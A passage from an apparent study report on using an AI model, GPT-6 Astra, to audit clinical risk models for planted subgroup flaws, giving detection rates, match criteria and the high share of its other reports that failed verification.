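| All | 69 of 72 | 24 of 24 | 1,089 | 434 | 491 | 164 |

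All three missed runs were on the same model, which had the smallest planted reversal. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95 per cent interval for the success rate is 80 to 99 per cent.

The planted subgroups are compositional failures in the strict sense. The tested model treats each condition normally in other patients, and the study measured the departure from a fit with separate effects only, on the log-odds scale. GPT-6 Astra found all eight subgroups in every run, which is much better than SAIA did on its two-attribute detectors. Part of the reason is that the tested model returns an exact number without noise, no image generator is needed to turn a request into a test, and a single call can cover many invented patients.

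The rule for a match was also fairly lenient. At least half of the patients in the reported and planted subgroups combined had to belong to both, and the reported subgroup had to show a departure at least half the planted size. A subgroup defined by only two of the three planted conditions could match if the third excluded few patients.

The other reports were far less reliable. The researchers had expected at most 10 per cent of the checkable ones to fail, but 655 of 1,089 (60 per cent) did. To pass, a reported effect had to average at least 0.25 in log-odds. Of the failures, 412 described an effect that was at least half the reported size but below that threshold, and another 79 described one that held for at least 5 per cent of patients. Most of the 412 were small steps, which decision trees and boosting machines produce by construction. The remaining 164 reports, 15 per cent of the checkable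 ones, did not match the model. Luck in sampling cannot explain these, because the model gives the same answer every time. The researchers suggest that some may hold only for the particular patient that GPT-6 Astra had constructed.

For subgroups, the share was worse than 15 per cent. Eighteen of the 55 reported weaknesses, a third, were not in the model. At least 24 of the 34 that passed were planted. That leaves at most 31 other reports, of which at most ten passed. Apart from the work on the planted flaw, a developer who acted on every combination in these lists would spend most of the effort on combinations with no sizeable weakness.

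The order of the list helps when the model has a flaw. The planted flaw was listed first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But on the clean models, 21 of 24 runs reported at least one problem, and in 11 of them the model did not have the first problem listed. The study proposes that a program check every report against the model before a person reads it, which only requires more queries.

The script's perfect score needs the same caution. Its writers knew the three types of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors and used the same measures as the judging program. GPT-6 Astra had no list and no search procedure, but its instructions also named the types of flaw. Its performance on a type of flaw not named in advance is unknown.

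The researchers also tested which unexpected relationships in the clean models hold for real patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601, and 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs. Of the relationships that remained after a check on the training data, 33 per cent held, about the same as the 30 per cent for an ordinary regression scan. A faithful description of a model can include noise that the model has learned.

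The eight planted flaws each affected a large subgroup, with between 6 and 13 per cent of the training patients. By comparison, one cell of a 1,440-cell grid holds 0.07 per cent of an evenly spread data set. A language model and a script both need far fewer queries to find a subgroup that big than to find one bad cell.
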